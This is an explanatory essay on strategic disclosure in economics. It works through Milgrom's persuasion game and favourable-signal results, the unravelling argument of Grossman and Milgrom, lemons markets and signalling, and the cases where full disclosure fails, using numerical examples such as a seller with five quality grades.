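# Strategic disclosure and unravelling: what withheld evidence reveals, and when an informed party still has to be trusted

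## The problem: evidence that can be withheld but not faked

Strategic disclosure is choosing which true facts to show someone in order to influence their decision. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime, fuel included, than some competing models. Every figure may be correct, but the customer still has reason to wonder what the salesman left off. Investors are in much the same position when a company's officers present audited accounts and a favourable forecast, as is a judge who sees only the documents a litigant chose to bring.

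In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used the name "persuasion game" for a situation in which an interested party gives information to a decision-maker and may withhold some of it but may not misreport it. If the interested party shows only what helps their own case, how much the decision-maker can learn depends largely on how the decision-maker interprets silence.

### A seller with five grades

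A small example shows most of the problem. A seller has one item, with a quality grade from 1 to 5. She knows the grade, but the buyer knows only that the five grades are equally likely. The item is worth $100 to him per grade, so a grade 4 item is worth $400. The seller can prove the grade at no cost or stay silent, but she cannot prove a false grade. She has no use for the item herself and wants the highest price she can get. The buyer pays what he expects the item to be worth, as he would have to if other buyers were bidding against him.

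The seller is the sender, the informed party who chooses what evidence to show. The buyer is the receiver, who reads the evidence and makes a decision. A firm facing a regulator and a litigant facing a judge are also senders. Concealment means that a sender shows less evidence than she could.

Before the seller does anything, the buyer holds a prior belief: one chance in five for each grade, an average grade of 3, and so a price of $300. What he believes after her move is his posterior belief. If she proves grade 4, the posterior is simple, since he is now certain. Silence is harder, and for that he needs Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of something observed. It is easiest to use in odds form. For any two grades A and B,

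posterior odds of A against B = prior odds of A against B × (probability of the observation if the grade is A ÷ probability of the observation if the grade is B).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Milgrom starts his analysis of good and bad news from this form of the rule.

Suppose the buyer thinks that a seller with grade 4 would stay silent one time in ten, and a seller with grade 2 five times in ten. The prior odds of grade 4 against grade 2 are 1 to 1. If the seller stays silent, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one fifth, so the posterior odds are 1 to 5. Considering only these two grades, silence has lowered the probability of grade 4 from 1/2 to 1/6. If the buyer had thought that sellers of every grade stay silent equally often, each likelihood ratio would have been 1 and he would still have offered $300. A receiver who treats silence in that way, and takes whatever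 the sender does show at face value, is called a naive receiver.

The buyer's figures of one in ten and five in ten were arbitrary, and he cannot keep them if sellers who expect him to hold them would behave differently. In an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other side does, and the buyer's beliefs about who stays silent match who actually does.

Taken loosely, that definition allows some strange cases. In one, the buyer resolves to pay $300 whatever the seller shows him. She then gains nothing by proving her grade and may as well keep quiet, and if sellers of every grade keep quiet, $300 is the correct price. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Milgrom discusses one just like it, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only empty ones, and finds it unreasonable. A buyer who has seen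 proof of grade 5 would hardly stick to $300 and lose the item to a rival. Milgrom therefore uses a stricter notion, the sequential equilibrium of Kreps and Wilson. It requires the buyer to form a belief consistent with any report he might receive, even an unexpected one, and to act on that belief in his own interest.

### Proof, talk and costly signals

The whole example depends on the seller being unable to fake a grade. Many real statements can be faked, and it matters a lot which kind a receiver is looking at.

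Verifiable evidence is evidence that a sender can withhold but cannot fake. The standard examples come from Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A buyer can weigh a diamond or count the oranges in a box. The buyer can check after the sale if the seller has promised in writing to take the diamond back should an independent party find it lighter than she stated. Grossman treats a checkable claim that the seller refuses to guarantee as no claim at all. A product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law can serve the same purpose as the guarantee. The sender still doesn't have to be precise. The owner of a one-ounce diamond can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or not mention the weight.

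Cheap talk consists of claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't test this because it is unclear what "best" means. The doctor might well have good evidence about his contribution to the study of ulcers, but a patient might need the equivalent of four years of medical school to follow it. So whether a claim is verifiable evidence or cheap talk depends partly on how hard it would be for the receiver to check. Cheap talk can still inform the receiver when the two sides want similar things, but a seller who always wants a higher price would claim grade 5 for any item.

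Costly signals persuade in a different way. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), employers can see an applicant's education but not his productivity. Half of the applicants, say, have a productivity of 1 and half have a productivity of 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y*, in money and effort, and the second group only *y*/2. In this example, education adds nothing to productivity. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least *y*\* of education has productivity 2 and everyone else has productivity 1, and they pay wages to match. A less productive applicant gets 1 without the education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so he forgoes it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 1 without it and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so he acquires it if *y*\* is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants acquire the education, so the employers'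 belief is correct.

The signal works only because it costs the less productive workers more. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive workers end up with 1, and the more productive end up with 2 minus a signalling cost of 0.75, or 1.25. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, but both are worse off.

Proof of a grade requires no such expense or effort. It convinces because only an item of grade 4 can produce proof of grade 4, whereas a diploma convinces because the wrong applicant would not find it worth getting. Grossman draws another contrast with Spence, whose receivers need to know how the signal correlates with quality across many senders. Grossman's buyer may be facing a single seller he has never dealt with, and he need only ask what she would have wanted to show if her product had been good.

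### Lemons: when the seller cannot prove anything

A market can do very badly when sellers can't prove the quality of their goods. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines this problem using the example of used cars, where "lemons" are bad cars. An owner learns over time whether his car is good, but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and the owners of good cars may prefer to keep them.

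Suppose that the seller in the five-grade example can no longer prove her grade, and that she would now rather keep the item than accept less than $80 per grade. The item is worth $100 per grade to the buyer, so a sale at the right price would benefit both at every grade. The buyer begins by offering $300, the value of the average item. But a seller with grade 4 wants at least $320 and a seller with grade 5 at least $400, so only the three lowest grades are for sale, and those are worth $200 on average. The buyer lowers his offer, and more sellers drop out.

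| Buyer's offer | Grades for sale at that price | Average worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1, 2, 3 | $200 |
| $200 | 1, 2 | $150 |
| $150 | 1 | $100 |
| $100 | 1 | $100 |

The offer settles at $100, and only the worst item changes hands. In Akerlof's own numerical example, no car sells at any price. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and the average worth to a buyer is 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. If both sides had the same information and buyers had enough money, trade would create an average gain of half a unit per car.

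Akerlof thought markets had ways to counteract this. He pointed to guarantees, to brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate, and to licences and diplomas that certify skill. He did not work out how owners of good cars would behave if they could prove their cars were good, or what buyers would then think of owners who offered no proof.

### The claim of unravelling

In unravelling, senders who are better than the average silent sender disclose their evidence, which lowers the average among those still silent, until silence indicates the worst case. In the five-grade example, the claim is that the buyer learns the grade even though the seller doesn't have to reveal it and would often prefer to hide it. Unravelling is driven by the receiver's skepticism, meaning that he assumes every report comes from the least favourable case consistent with it. If the claim holds, a law against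 lying is enough, and requiring disclosure adds nothing. But the claim depends on strong conditions. Showing the evidence must be free, and the buyer must know that the seller has it. Milgrom acknowledged the second condition. His model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested, but did not pursue, a version in which the buyer cannot tell how many pieces of data the seller holds.

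The idea grew out of the lemons problem, in which participants with above-average quality dislike a price based on the average. In Akerlof's model, such owners leave the market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, gave them the option of having their quality certified and found that the process "unravels from the top down". He assumed perfect certificates, and De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect ones stop the process before it has separated every quality. In response, *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* argues that full separation can survive once the model includes the buyer's decision about whether to buy.

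Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied the question in securities law. They analysed tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy a company's shares and must by law state his purpose. Grossman then generalised their result to the sale of goods. He thought the result fairly obvious under free entry, since good sellers will always want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He therefore studied a monopolist whose customers have no past experience of the firm and will never deal with it again, a case in which concealment looked most attractive. He found that even this firm does best to disclose everything if its customers are rational.

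Milgrom's paper appeared in the same year and turned the argument into a game with an explicit equilibrium. In a footnote, Milgrom describes his proof as essentially Grossman's with a slightly different equilibrium concept. Grossman cites an October 1980 discussion paper by Milgrom as a game-theoretic version of the same argument. Neither paper contains data.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

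A proof can establish that full disclosure follows from a given list of assumptions, and theorists can then drop the assumptions one at a time to see which ones the result depends on. But these models assume that the buyer reasons about the seller's motives without error, and a proof cannot establish whether actual buyers do.

Laboratory experiments are well suited to that question. The experimenter assigns the grades, and so knows what each sender withheld and what each receiver guessed. If senders with grade 3 keep quiet, the experimenter can check whether they misjudged the receivers or whether the receivers did guess too high when senders were silent. The weakness is that the experimenter also tells everyone the rules, so receivers know for certain that the sender holds evidence and could show it for free. A customer in a shop or an official reading a company's filing often doesn't know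 that.

Data from real markets reflect real stakes and experienced players, but the researcher, like the buyer, usually can't see what firms withhold. To find out, she needs something like an audit or a new law that makes disclosure compulsory. Even then, she can't assume that a firm that published nothing before the law was hiding something, because it may never have paid for the test.

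## What makes one piece of news better than another: Milgrom's representation results

The seller in the five-grade example could prove the grade itself, and everyone agrees that proof of grade 4 is better news than proof of grade 3. Most evidence, such as a test result, a profit figure or a referee's report, is only more likely at some levels of quality than at others, and two readers may disagree about whether it is encouraging. Milgrom therefore began by working out when everyone must agree that one piece of evidence is better news than another.

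Milgrom calls a piece of evidence a signal and writes the unknown quality as a number θ (theta). The expression f(x|θ) is the probability of signal x when quality is θ, or the probability density if signals vary continuously.

### A test with two results

Suppose a product is either good or bad. Good products pass a certain test with probability 0.9, and bad ones pass with probability 0.3. A buyer starts with even odds that the product is good. A pass multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the probability that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 1/7, so the probability falls to 0.125. A buyer who started with different odds would reach different probabilities.

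| Probability of a good product before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The pessimist is still gloomier after a pass than the optimist is after a fail. But both would rather see a pass, and so would any other buyer who isn't already certain.

### The definition

With more than two levels of quality, it is less clear what counts as a better belief. Here are three beliefs about an item that might have grade 1, 2 or 3.

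| Belief | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Belief C has the highest average, but a buyer who only needs grade 2 or better would prefer A, which gives him a 0.8 chance of getting it, compared with 0.7 under C. Buyers can't disagree in this way about A and B, because A gives a lower chance of grade 1 and also a lower chance of grade 2 or less (0.5, compared with 0.7 under B).

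Economists call the relation between A and B first-order stochastic dominance. One belief dominates another if the probability that quality is *t* or less is never higher under the first belief, for any level *t*, and is lower for at least one *t*. Equivalently, everyone who likes higher quality prefers the dominating belief, however much they value each extra step of quality.

Signal x is more favourable than signal y if, for every prior that is not already certain, the belief after x dominates the belief after y. The definition excludes priors that are already certain because no evidence can change them.

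### Proposition 1: the ratio must rise with quality

Nobody could check that definition directly, since there are infinitely many priors. Proposition 1 replaces it with a condition on the signals alone: x is more favourable than y exactly when the ratio

f(x|θ) ÷ f(y|θ)

rises with θ. For the test, the ratio of pass to fail is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, for bad products and 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for good ones.

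The condition is necessary because the definition covers every prior, including very simple ones. Take any two levels of quality, L below H, and a reader who gives each of them probability one half. By Bayes' rule, his odds of H against L are f(x|H) ÷ f(x|L) after x and f(y|H) ÷ f(y|L) after y. When only two levels are possible, one belief dominates another simply by making H more likely. So if x is more favourable,

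f(x|H) ÷ f(x|L) > f(y|H) ÷ f(y|L),

which rearranges to

f(x|H) ÷ f(y|H) > f(x|L) ÷ f(y|L).

Since L and H could be any two levels, the ratio must rise throughout.

For the converse, suppose the ratio rises, and take any prior g and any cut-off *t* with some prior probability on each side. For every level *l* at or below the cut-off and every level *h* above it, the rising ratio gives

f(x|h) × f(y|l) > f(y|h) × f(x|l).

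Multiply both sides by the prior probabilities g(h) and g(l), then add up over all the high levels and all the low ones. Write High(x) for the sum of g(h)f(x|h) over the levels above the cut-off and Low(x) for the sum of g(l)f(x|l) over the rest, and do the same for y. The result is

High(x) × Low(y) > High(y) × Low(x),

or High(x) ÷ Low(x) > High(y) ÷ Low(y). These two fractions are the posterior odds that quality lies above the cut-off, after x and after y. So x leaves a smaller probability that quality is *t* or less. The same holds at every other such cut-off, so the belief after x dominates. If quality varies continuously, integrals take the place of the sums.

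In a footnote, Milgrom considers a looser kind of dominance, which requires agreement only among people who both like quality and dislike risk. It would rank signals the same way, because the two kinds of dominance coincide when the prior allows only two quality levels, and the first half of the proof used only such priors.

### When signals are numbers

Some signals, such as test scores and profits, already have a numerical order. A family of signals has the strict monotone likelihood ratio property if, for any two signals x > y, the ratio f(x|θ) ÷ f(y|θ) rises with quality θ. Higher signals are then relatively more probable when quality is higher. By Proposition 2, which follows directly from Proposition 1, this property holds exactly when a higher signal is always more favourable than a lower one.

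Many standard distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Suppose a measuring device reads the true quality θ plus a normally distributed error with variance σ². The likelihood ratio of reading x to reading y is then a constant times exp(θ(x − y)/σ²), which rises with θ whenever x is larger than y. If the variance is 1 and x is one point higher than y, each extra unit of quality multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

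The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that a reading equal to quality plus an independent error works like this if and only if the density of the error is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal, exponential and logistic distributions meet this condition, but the Pareto and Cauchy distributions, which produce very large errors far more often, do not.

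When errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a higher reading can be worse news. Let quality be either 0 or 2, with even odds, and let the probability density of a reading x be proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the quality. A reading of 3 favours quality 2 by 5 to 1, so the probability of quality 2 is 0.83. A reading of 20 favours it by only 401 to 325, which gives a probability of 0.55. The reader concludes that the device has probably malfunctioned and returns most of the way to his prior. Dawid found in 1973 that when errors have sufficiently heavy tails relative to the prior, readers in effect reject extreme observations. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) contrasts this finding with Milgrom's.

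Moderate errors can also make a higher grade worse news than a lower one. *Information and Learning* takes an example from Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) in which a journal's referees give a paper its correct grade with probability 0.8, a grade two steps too high with probability 0.1, and a grade two steps too low with probability 0.1. Suppose 1% of papers deserve an A, 10% an A−, 30% a B+ and 20% a B, and practically none deserve an A+. Of all papers, 0.8% deserve an A and get one, while 3% deserve a B+ and get an A by mistake, so almost four in five papers graded A deserve a B+. Another 8% of all papers deserve an A− and get one, while 2% deserve a B and get an A− by mistake, so papers graded A− are better on average than papers graded A. In Lagziel and Lehrer's own version, an editor who accepts only the top-rated 5% of papers publishes work that averages close to B+. If she accepts the top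 13%, the average rises to A−.

Chambers and Healy found a stronger result in 2011. For any uncertain quality within fixed bounds, there are measurement errors that are symmetric and average zero, with larger errors no more likely than smaller ones, yet the belief after some lower reading dominates the belief after a higher one. So a higher reading can be worse news than a lower one even when the measurement is unbiased and its error curve looks ordinary.

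### Reducing a file of evidence to one number

Signals are often things like geological reports or satellite photographs rather than numbers, and Milgrom allows for this. Two signals are equivalent if they have the same likelihood ratio for every pair of qualities. Equivalent signals lead to the same belief from any prior. Two signals are comparable if they are equivalent or if one is more favourable than the other.

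By Proposition 3, if every two signals in a collection are comparable, each can be replaced by a single number without losing anything relevant to quality, and those numbers have the strict monotone likelihood ratio property. The proof takes any prior that isn't certain and any bounded payoff that increases with quality, then scores each signal by the expected payoff after seeing it. A more favourable signal gets a higher score because dominance guarantees a higher expected payoff, and equivalent signals get equal scores. The choice of prior and payoff affects the scores but not their order.

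The test from the start of the section is a simple example of this. Suppose a product takes it three times, with independent results. Two passes and a fail, in any order, multiply the odds that the product is good by 3 × 3 × 1/7, or 9/7, so a buyer who started at even odds now puts the probability at 0.56. Three passes would give 0.96, and one pass and two fails would give 0.06. A buyer who knows the number of passes learns nothing more about quality from the full record. With only two levels of quality, any two signals can be ranked, because each has a single likelihood ratio. With three levels, ranking can fail.

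### Good news, bad news and news that is neither

A signal is neutral if it leaves every prior unchanged, which happens exactly when its probability is the same at every quality. A signal more favourable than this is good news, and its probability rises with quality, while a less favourable one is bad news, and its probability falls. For example, a month without a breakdown is good news about a machine's reliability.

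The same fact can be good news to one buyer and bad news to another, depending on what they already believe. Suppose a used car has a replacement gearbox with probability 0.2 if its quality is low, 0.6 if it is middle and 0.3 if it is high, because owners of neglected cars rarely pay for a replacement and owners of the best cars rarely need one. A buyer who thinks the car is equally likely to be low or middle quality raises his probability of middle from 0.5 to 0.75 when he learns of the replacement. A buyer who thinks it is equally likely to be middle or high quality lowers his probability of high from 0.5 to 0.33.

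| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a replaced gearbox | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the original gearbox | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ratio of the first to the second | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

The ratio rises and then falls, so neither gearbox is more favourable than the other. The result cannot be ranked against its own absence.

Individual buyers may still find it easy to rank the two findings about the gearbox. A buyer who is 90% sure that the car is low quality, and splits the remaining 10% evenly, ends with an 80% chance of low quality if the gearbox is new and 93% if it is original. His chance of high quality is 6.7% if the gearbox is new and 4.5% if it is original, so for him the belief after a replacement dominates. *Information and Learning* stresses that dominance for every prior is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property, while dominance for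 some prior is a weaker condition.

### Vague reports

A truthful but vague sender might say that a product scored between 60 and 80, or at least 60. Proposition 4 ranks such statements when the underlying scores have the strict monotone likelihood ratio property. One interval is more favourable than another if at least one of its ends is higher than the corresponding end of the other and neither is lower.

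The intervals 60–80 and 50–70 illustrate the proof. For any prior and any payoff that increases with quality, the expected payoff from an interval is an average of the expected payoffs from the exact scores inside it, which are higher for higher scores by Proposition 2. Both intervals contain the stretch from 60 to 70. The interval 60–80 adds better scores to that stretch, which raises the expected payoff, while 50–70 adds worse scores, which lowers it. If two intervals don't overlap, the higher one is better because every score in it is better than every score in the other. The proposition being proved doesn't cover an interval that lies strictly inside another, such as 60–70 within 50–90.

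This ranking treats the interval as the whole of what the reader knows. A skeptical buyer would also ask why the sender was vague.

### Share prices, incentive pay and auctions

Milgrom first applied the ranking to a stock market. His investors are identical, and each holds one safe security and one risky one. Because they dislike risk, the price of the risky security is its average return under an adjusted version of their belief, which puts more weight on outcomes in which they would be poor and an extra dollar would matter more. Suppose the return is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in the bad case. They weight the two outcomes 2 to 1, and the price is 0.83. News that is three times as likely in the good case as in the bad one shifts the weights to 2 to 3 and the price to 1.10. More favourable news always raises the price, because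 the definition of "more favourable" covers every prior and the adjusted belief is another prior.

The second application concerns an owner who can't observe how hard a manager works and has to base pay on profit. The best contract doesn't always pay more for higher profit. Suppose effort can be anywhere between 0 and 0.9, luck is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and profit is their sum. A profit of 1.0 can only come from good luck and no effort, whereas a profit of 0.1 requires an effort of 0.1, so an owner who wants effort may sensibly pay less for the larger profit. Milgrom showed that if profit has the monotone likelihood ratio property as a signal of effort, the best contract does pay more for higher profit. Pay also rises more steeply with profit than it would under a contract designed only to share risk.

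His last application is a sealed-bid auction for oil rights on an unexplored tract of land. Each bidder has an estimate of what the oil is worth and bids no less when the estimate is higher. The winner learns that every rival bid less than he did. By Proposition 4, this is bad news compared with knowing nothing about the rivals, so on average the winner's own estimate was too high, which economists call the winner's curse. The curse is worse when the winning bid is low, because every rival's estimate must then have been low too. Rivals with fairly high estimates could still have bid less than a very high winning bid.

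### Why skepticism needs an agreed worst

The car with the gearbox also shows why the ranking matters for disclosure. Suppose the seller can prove which gearbox the car has but shows neither buyer anything. Each buyer should assume the worst, which is an original gearbox for the buyer choosing between low and middle quality and a replacement for the buyer choosing between middle and high. A seller who doesn't know which buyer she is facing can't tell which fact to prove.

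A seller who faces one buyer and knows that buyer's prior can rank any two pieces of evidence. In Milgrom's sales model, evidence affects how much the buyer purchases only by changing expected quality, which is a single number. His proof that such a buyer gets full disclosure requires only this ranking. He uses the monotone likelihood ratio property for a harder case, in which the seller can show only some of her data. The ranking that holds for every prior is most useful when many people with different priors will read the same evidence, as with a published report.

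Even with an agreed order of quality, skepticism may not deter concealment if senders want different things. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), a skeptical receiver assumes that a message came from the lowest type that could have sent it, where a sender's type is her private information. This deters concealment when every sender wants to look like a higher type. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) drops the assumption that they all do. It defines a worst-case type as one that none of the other possible senders of the message would want to be mistaken for. To find it, draw an arrow from one type to another whenever the first would gain by passing for the second. Every group of types has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows never form a loop. If sellers all want a higher price, every arrow points towards higher quality, and the worst-case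 type is the lowest.

In an example from *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), the arrows do form loops. Senders with types above one half gain if the receiver takes them for types below it, and those below gain from the opposite mistake. Whether the receiver attributes silence to a low type or a high one, the types on the other side of one half do better by keeping quiet than by proving what they are.

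## Why a skeptical buyer gets full disclosure

### The five grades, step by step

Suppose the buyer in the five-grade example starts by expecting every seller to stay silent. Their average grade is 3, so he offers $300 for an item without proof. But a seller with grade 5 can get $500 by proving it and a seller with grade 4 can get $400, so both would rather disclose. The buyer realizes this, so he expects silence only from grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, and lowers his offer to $200. At that price a seller with grade 3 prefers to prove it, and the same reasoning then applies to grade 2.

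| Grades the buyer expects to be silent | Offer without proof | Grades that do better with proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $300 | 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | $200 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | $150 | 2 |
| 1 | $100 | none |

The buyer goes through these steps in his head before he makes any offer. The offers drop as they did in the lemons example, but here all five items sell, each for what it is worth to him.

The buyer's beliefs match the sellers' behaviour only in the last row. A seller with grade 1 gets $100 whether or not she proves it. If she does prove it, the buyer never meets a silent seller, so experience can't contradict what he believes about silent sellers. He still has to assume the worst about them, because if he offered even $110 for an item without proof, sellers with grade 1 would stop proving their grade and collect the extra $10.

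There is also a quicker argument. If the buyer can't tell a group of different grades apart, he pays their average value. The seller of the best grade would then earn more by proving it, so no such group can last. *From Design to Disclosure* separates the two arguments. The buyer's pessimism about silence explains why full disclosure is an equilibrium, and the instability of every such group explains why it is the only one.

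### Milgrom's sales game

Milgrom proved the result for a seller who holds many pieces of data and can be as vague as she likes. The buyer chooses how many units, *q*, to buy at a fixed price *p*. If the quality is θ, *q* units are worth θF(*q*) to him, where F rises with *q* at a decreasing rate. The seller earns a commission that rises with *q*. If F(*q*) is 2√*q* over the range that matters and the price is 1, the buyer does best to order the square of the quality he expects, so he orders 4 units if he expects a quality of 2 and 9 if he expects 3.

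The seller's full data are x. She reports a set of possible data, and the only rule is that the set must contain x. She can report x exactly, a range that includes it, or the set of all possible data, which is the same as staying silent.

The buyer then forms a conjecture, which is a set of possibilities that falls within the report and can be narrower than it. If the seller says her product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

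A sequential equilibrium of this game meets three conditions. After any report, the buyer orders the quantity that is best for him given his conjecture about the seller's data. The seller chooses the truthful report that sells the most units. For any report that sellers actually make, the buyer's conjecture is exactly the set of data that would lead a seller to make it.

By Proposition 6, the seller uses a strategy of full disclosure in every sequential equilibrium, which means her report leads the buyer to order what he would have ordered if he had seen all her data. She can leave out details that don't affect expected quality. For example, if her product passed two of three tests, she doesn't have to say which one it failed.

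### The proof

E[θ | x] is the expected quality given the seller's data, x, and E[θ | r(x)] is the expected quality given only her report, r(x).

1. The seller could have reported exactly x. The buyer's conjecture has to lie inside the report, so he would have believed her. Since she chose r(x) instead, r(x) must sell at least as many units.
2. The buyer orders more only when he expects higher quality. So E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)], whatever the data.
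3. Now average both sides over all the data the seller might have had. The left side averages to E[θ], the quality the buyer expected at the start. The right side does too, because his conjectures are correct and correct beliefs average out to the prior.
4. If the right side were larger for some of the data and never smaller, its average would be larger. The averages are equal, so the two sides are equal for all data, apart from cases with probability zero.

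If all five grades of seller stay silent and get $300, grades 1 and 2 gain $200 and $100 compared with proving their grades, grade 3 breaks even, and grades 4 and 5 lose $100 and $200. These amounts add up to zero, as they must whenever the buyer pays everyone in a group the group's average value. Since any seller can avoid a loss by proving her grade, no seller can make a gain by staying silent.

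The buyer's skepticism follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a seller says that her product scored between 60 and 80. A second seller, whose product scored exactly 60, could have said the same. In equilibrium, that second seller gets only what a score of 60 is worth. If the vague report earned more, she would switch to it, so the buyer must treat "between 60 and 80" as 60. This argument requires every report to have a worst case. If expected quality could fall ever closer to some limit without reaching it, then whatever the buyer believed about a silent seller's quality, some seller would have data worse than that belief and would gain by keeping quiet. Milgrom notes that the game then has no sequential equilibrium.

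Grossman's monopolist faces the same skepticism. If the owner of a one-ounce diamond says only that it weighs at least half an ounce, buyers reason that the owner of anything heavier would have said so, and they pay only the price of a half-ounce diamond.

The proof also shows why Milgrom has to rule out a buyer who ignores every report. That buyer orders the same quantity even when a report proves that quality is high, so the second step fails and a seller with good data has no reason to disclose it.

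### What the result assumes

The argument relies on several conditions:

- The seller cannot make a false report.
- She can prove exactly what she knows.
- Showing the evidence costs her nothing.
- The buyer knows what evidence she has.
- He knows which way she wants to influence him.
- Any improvement in his belief, however small, leads him to do something she prefers.
- He works out what silence implies, and he cannot bind himself to ignore evidence.

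Some of these conditions can be relaxed slightly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that unravelling can still occur if disclosure costs little enough. In the five-grade example, proof could cost up to $100. But a naive buyer would pay a silent seller $300, so sellers with lower grades would have no reason to disclose them.

The argument for full disclosure depends heavily on Milgrom's own caveat that the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". In the earlier example, good products pass a test with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3. A buyer who starts at even odds and sees two passes puts the probability of a good product at 0.9. If he knows that the seller ran a third test and left it out, he assumes it was a fail, and the probability drops to 0.56. A seller who ran only two tests deserves the 0.9, but she may be unable to prove that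 there was no third test. The sales game avoids this problem because the buyer knows how many pieces of data the seller holds and can see when one is missing.

The condition that the seller can prove exactly what she knows is also easy to overlook. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) describes a firm that can hire an applicant for finance or accounting, or reject him. Every applicant likes finance best and rejection least. Half are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled, but not in which field.

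Suppose skilled applicants show the degree and say nothing more. The firm sees a 50% chance of a good match in either department and an expected loss of 0.5, so it rejects them all. It can do better by asking which skill they have, but accountants are tempted to claim to be analysts. In the equilibrium Wu describes, half of the accountants do so. The firm then hires only half of the people who ask for finance, so an accountant gains nothing by lying. The firm learns who is skilled, but never learns for certain who is an analyst. If the degree showed which skill an applicant had, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

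### When the buyer can only accept or reject

Many decisions have only two possible outcomes, so slightly better news may not bring a slightly better response. A regulator approves a product or doesn't, and a court finds for one side or the other. Suppose the price in the five-grade example is fixed at $300 and the buyer accepts if the expected grade is at least 3. If all sellers stay silent, the expected grade is exactly 3 and he accepts. Sellers with grades 3, 4 and 5 could prove their grades but would gain nothing, since he is already buying. Sellers with grades 1 and 2 would lose the sale if they proved theirs. Silence by all sellers is therefore an equilibrium in which the buyer accepts even items of grades 1 and 2.

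The proof of Proposition 6 fails at its second step. The seller still sells at least as much with her report as she would with an exact one, but this no longer implies that the buyer's estimate of quality is at least as high. The seller with grade 5 lets him think that her item has an average grade of 3, because correcting him wouldn't change what he does.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives a test for which outcomes are possible when the buyer has a limited number of options. If each grade always leads to the same decision, an outcome is an equilibrium when every seller does at least as well as she would by proving her grade, and each of the buyer's decisions is right on average for the grades that lead to it. Here, the buyer must accept grades 3, 4 and 5, and the accepted grades must average at least 3, so four outcomes qualify.

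| Grades the buyer accepts | A report that achieves this | Average accepted grade | Buyer's average gain per seller he meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | "At least 3" | 4 | $60 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | "At least 2" | 3.5 | $40 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | "Not 2" | 3.25 | $20 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Silence | 3 | $0 |

Full disclosure would give the buyer the $60 in the top row. In the bottom row, he does no better than if he bought nothing. The theory doesn't determine which outcome to expect, but economists have proposed criteria for choosing among equilibria. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026), for example, gives conditions under which one such criterion usually leaves essentially one way of grouping senders.

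A higher standard helps only partly. If the buyer insisted on an expected grade of 3.5, he would reject silent sellers, but a seller with grade 2 would still pass by saying "at least 2".

Giving the buyer a third option doesn't restore full disclosure either. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) consider a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. He buys the product if he expects a quality of at least 0.5, and includes the add-on if he expects at least 0.75. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the product with the add-on.

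In the seller's best equilibrium, she sells the bundle when quality is above 0.6875 or between 0.25 and 0.3125. In those cases she reports only that quality lies in one of these two ranges, which together average exactly 0.75. She sells the product alone when quality falls between those ranges, and nothing when it is below 0.25. Her average profit is 0.5625, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure. Part of that gain comes from items that would not have sold if the buyer had known their quality.

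Being able to prove her quality still limits how much the seller can hide. If the product alone earned her 0.6, her ideal plan would be to sell it alone whenever her quality was at most about 0.83. But she couldn't keep to that plan, because she would prove any quality above 0.75 and sell the bundle.

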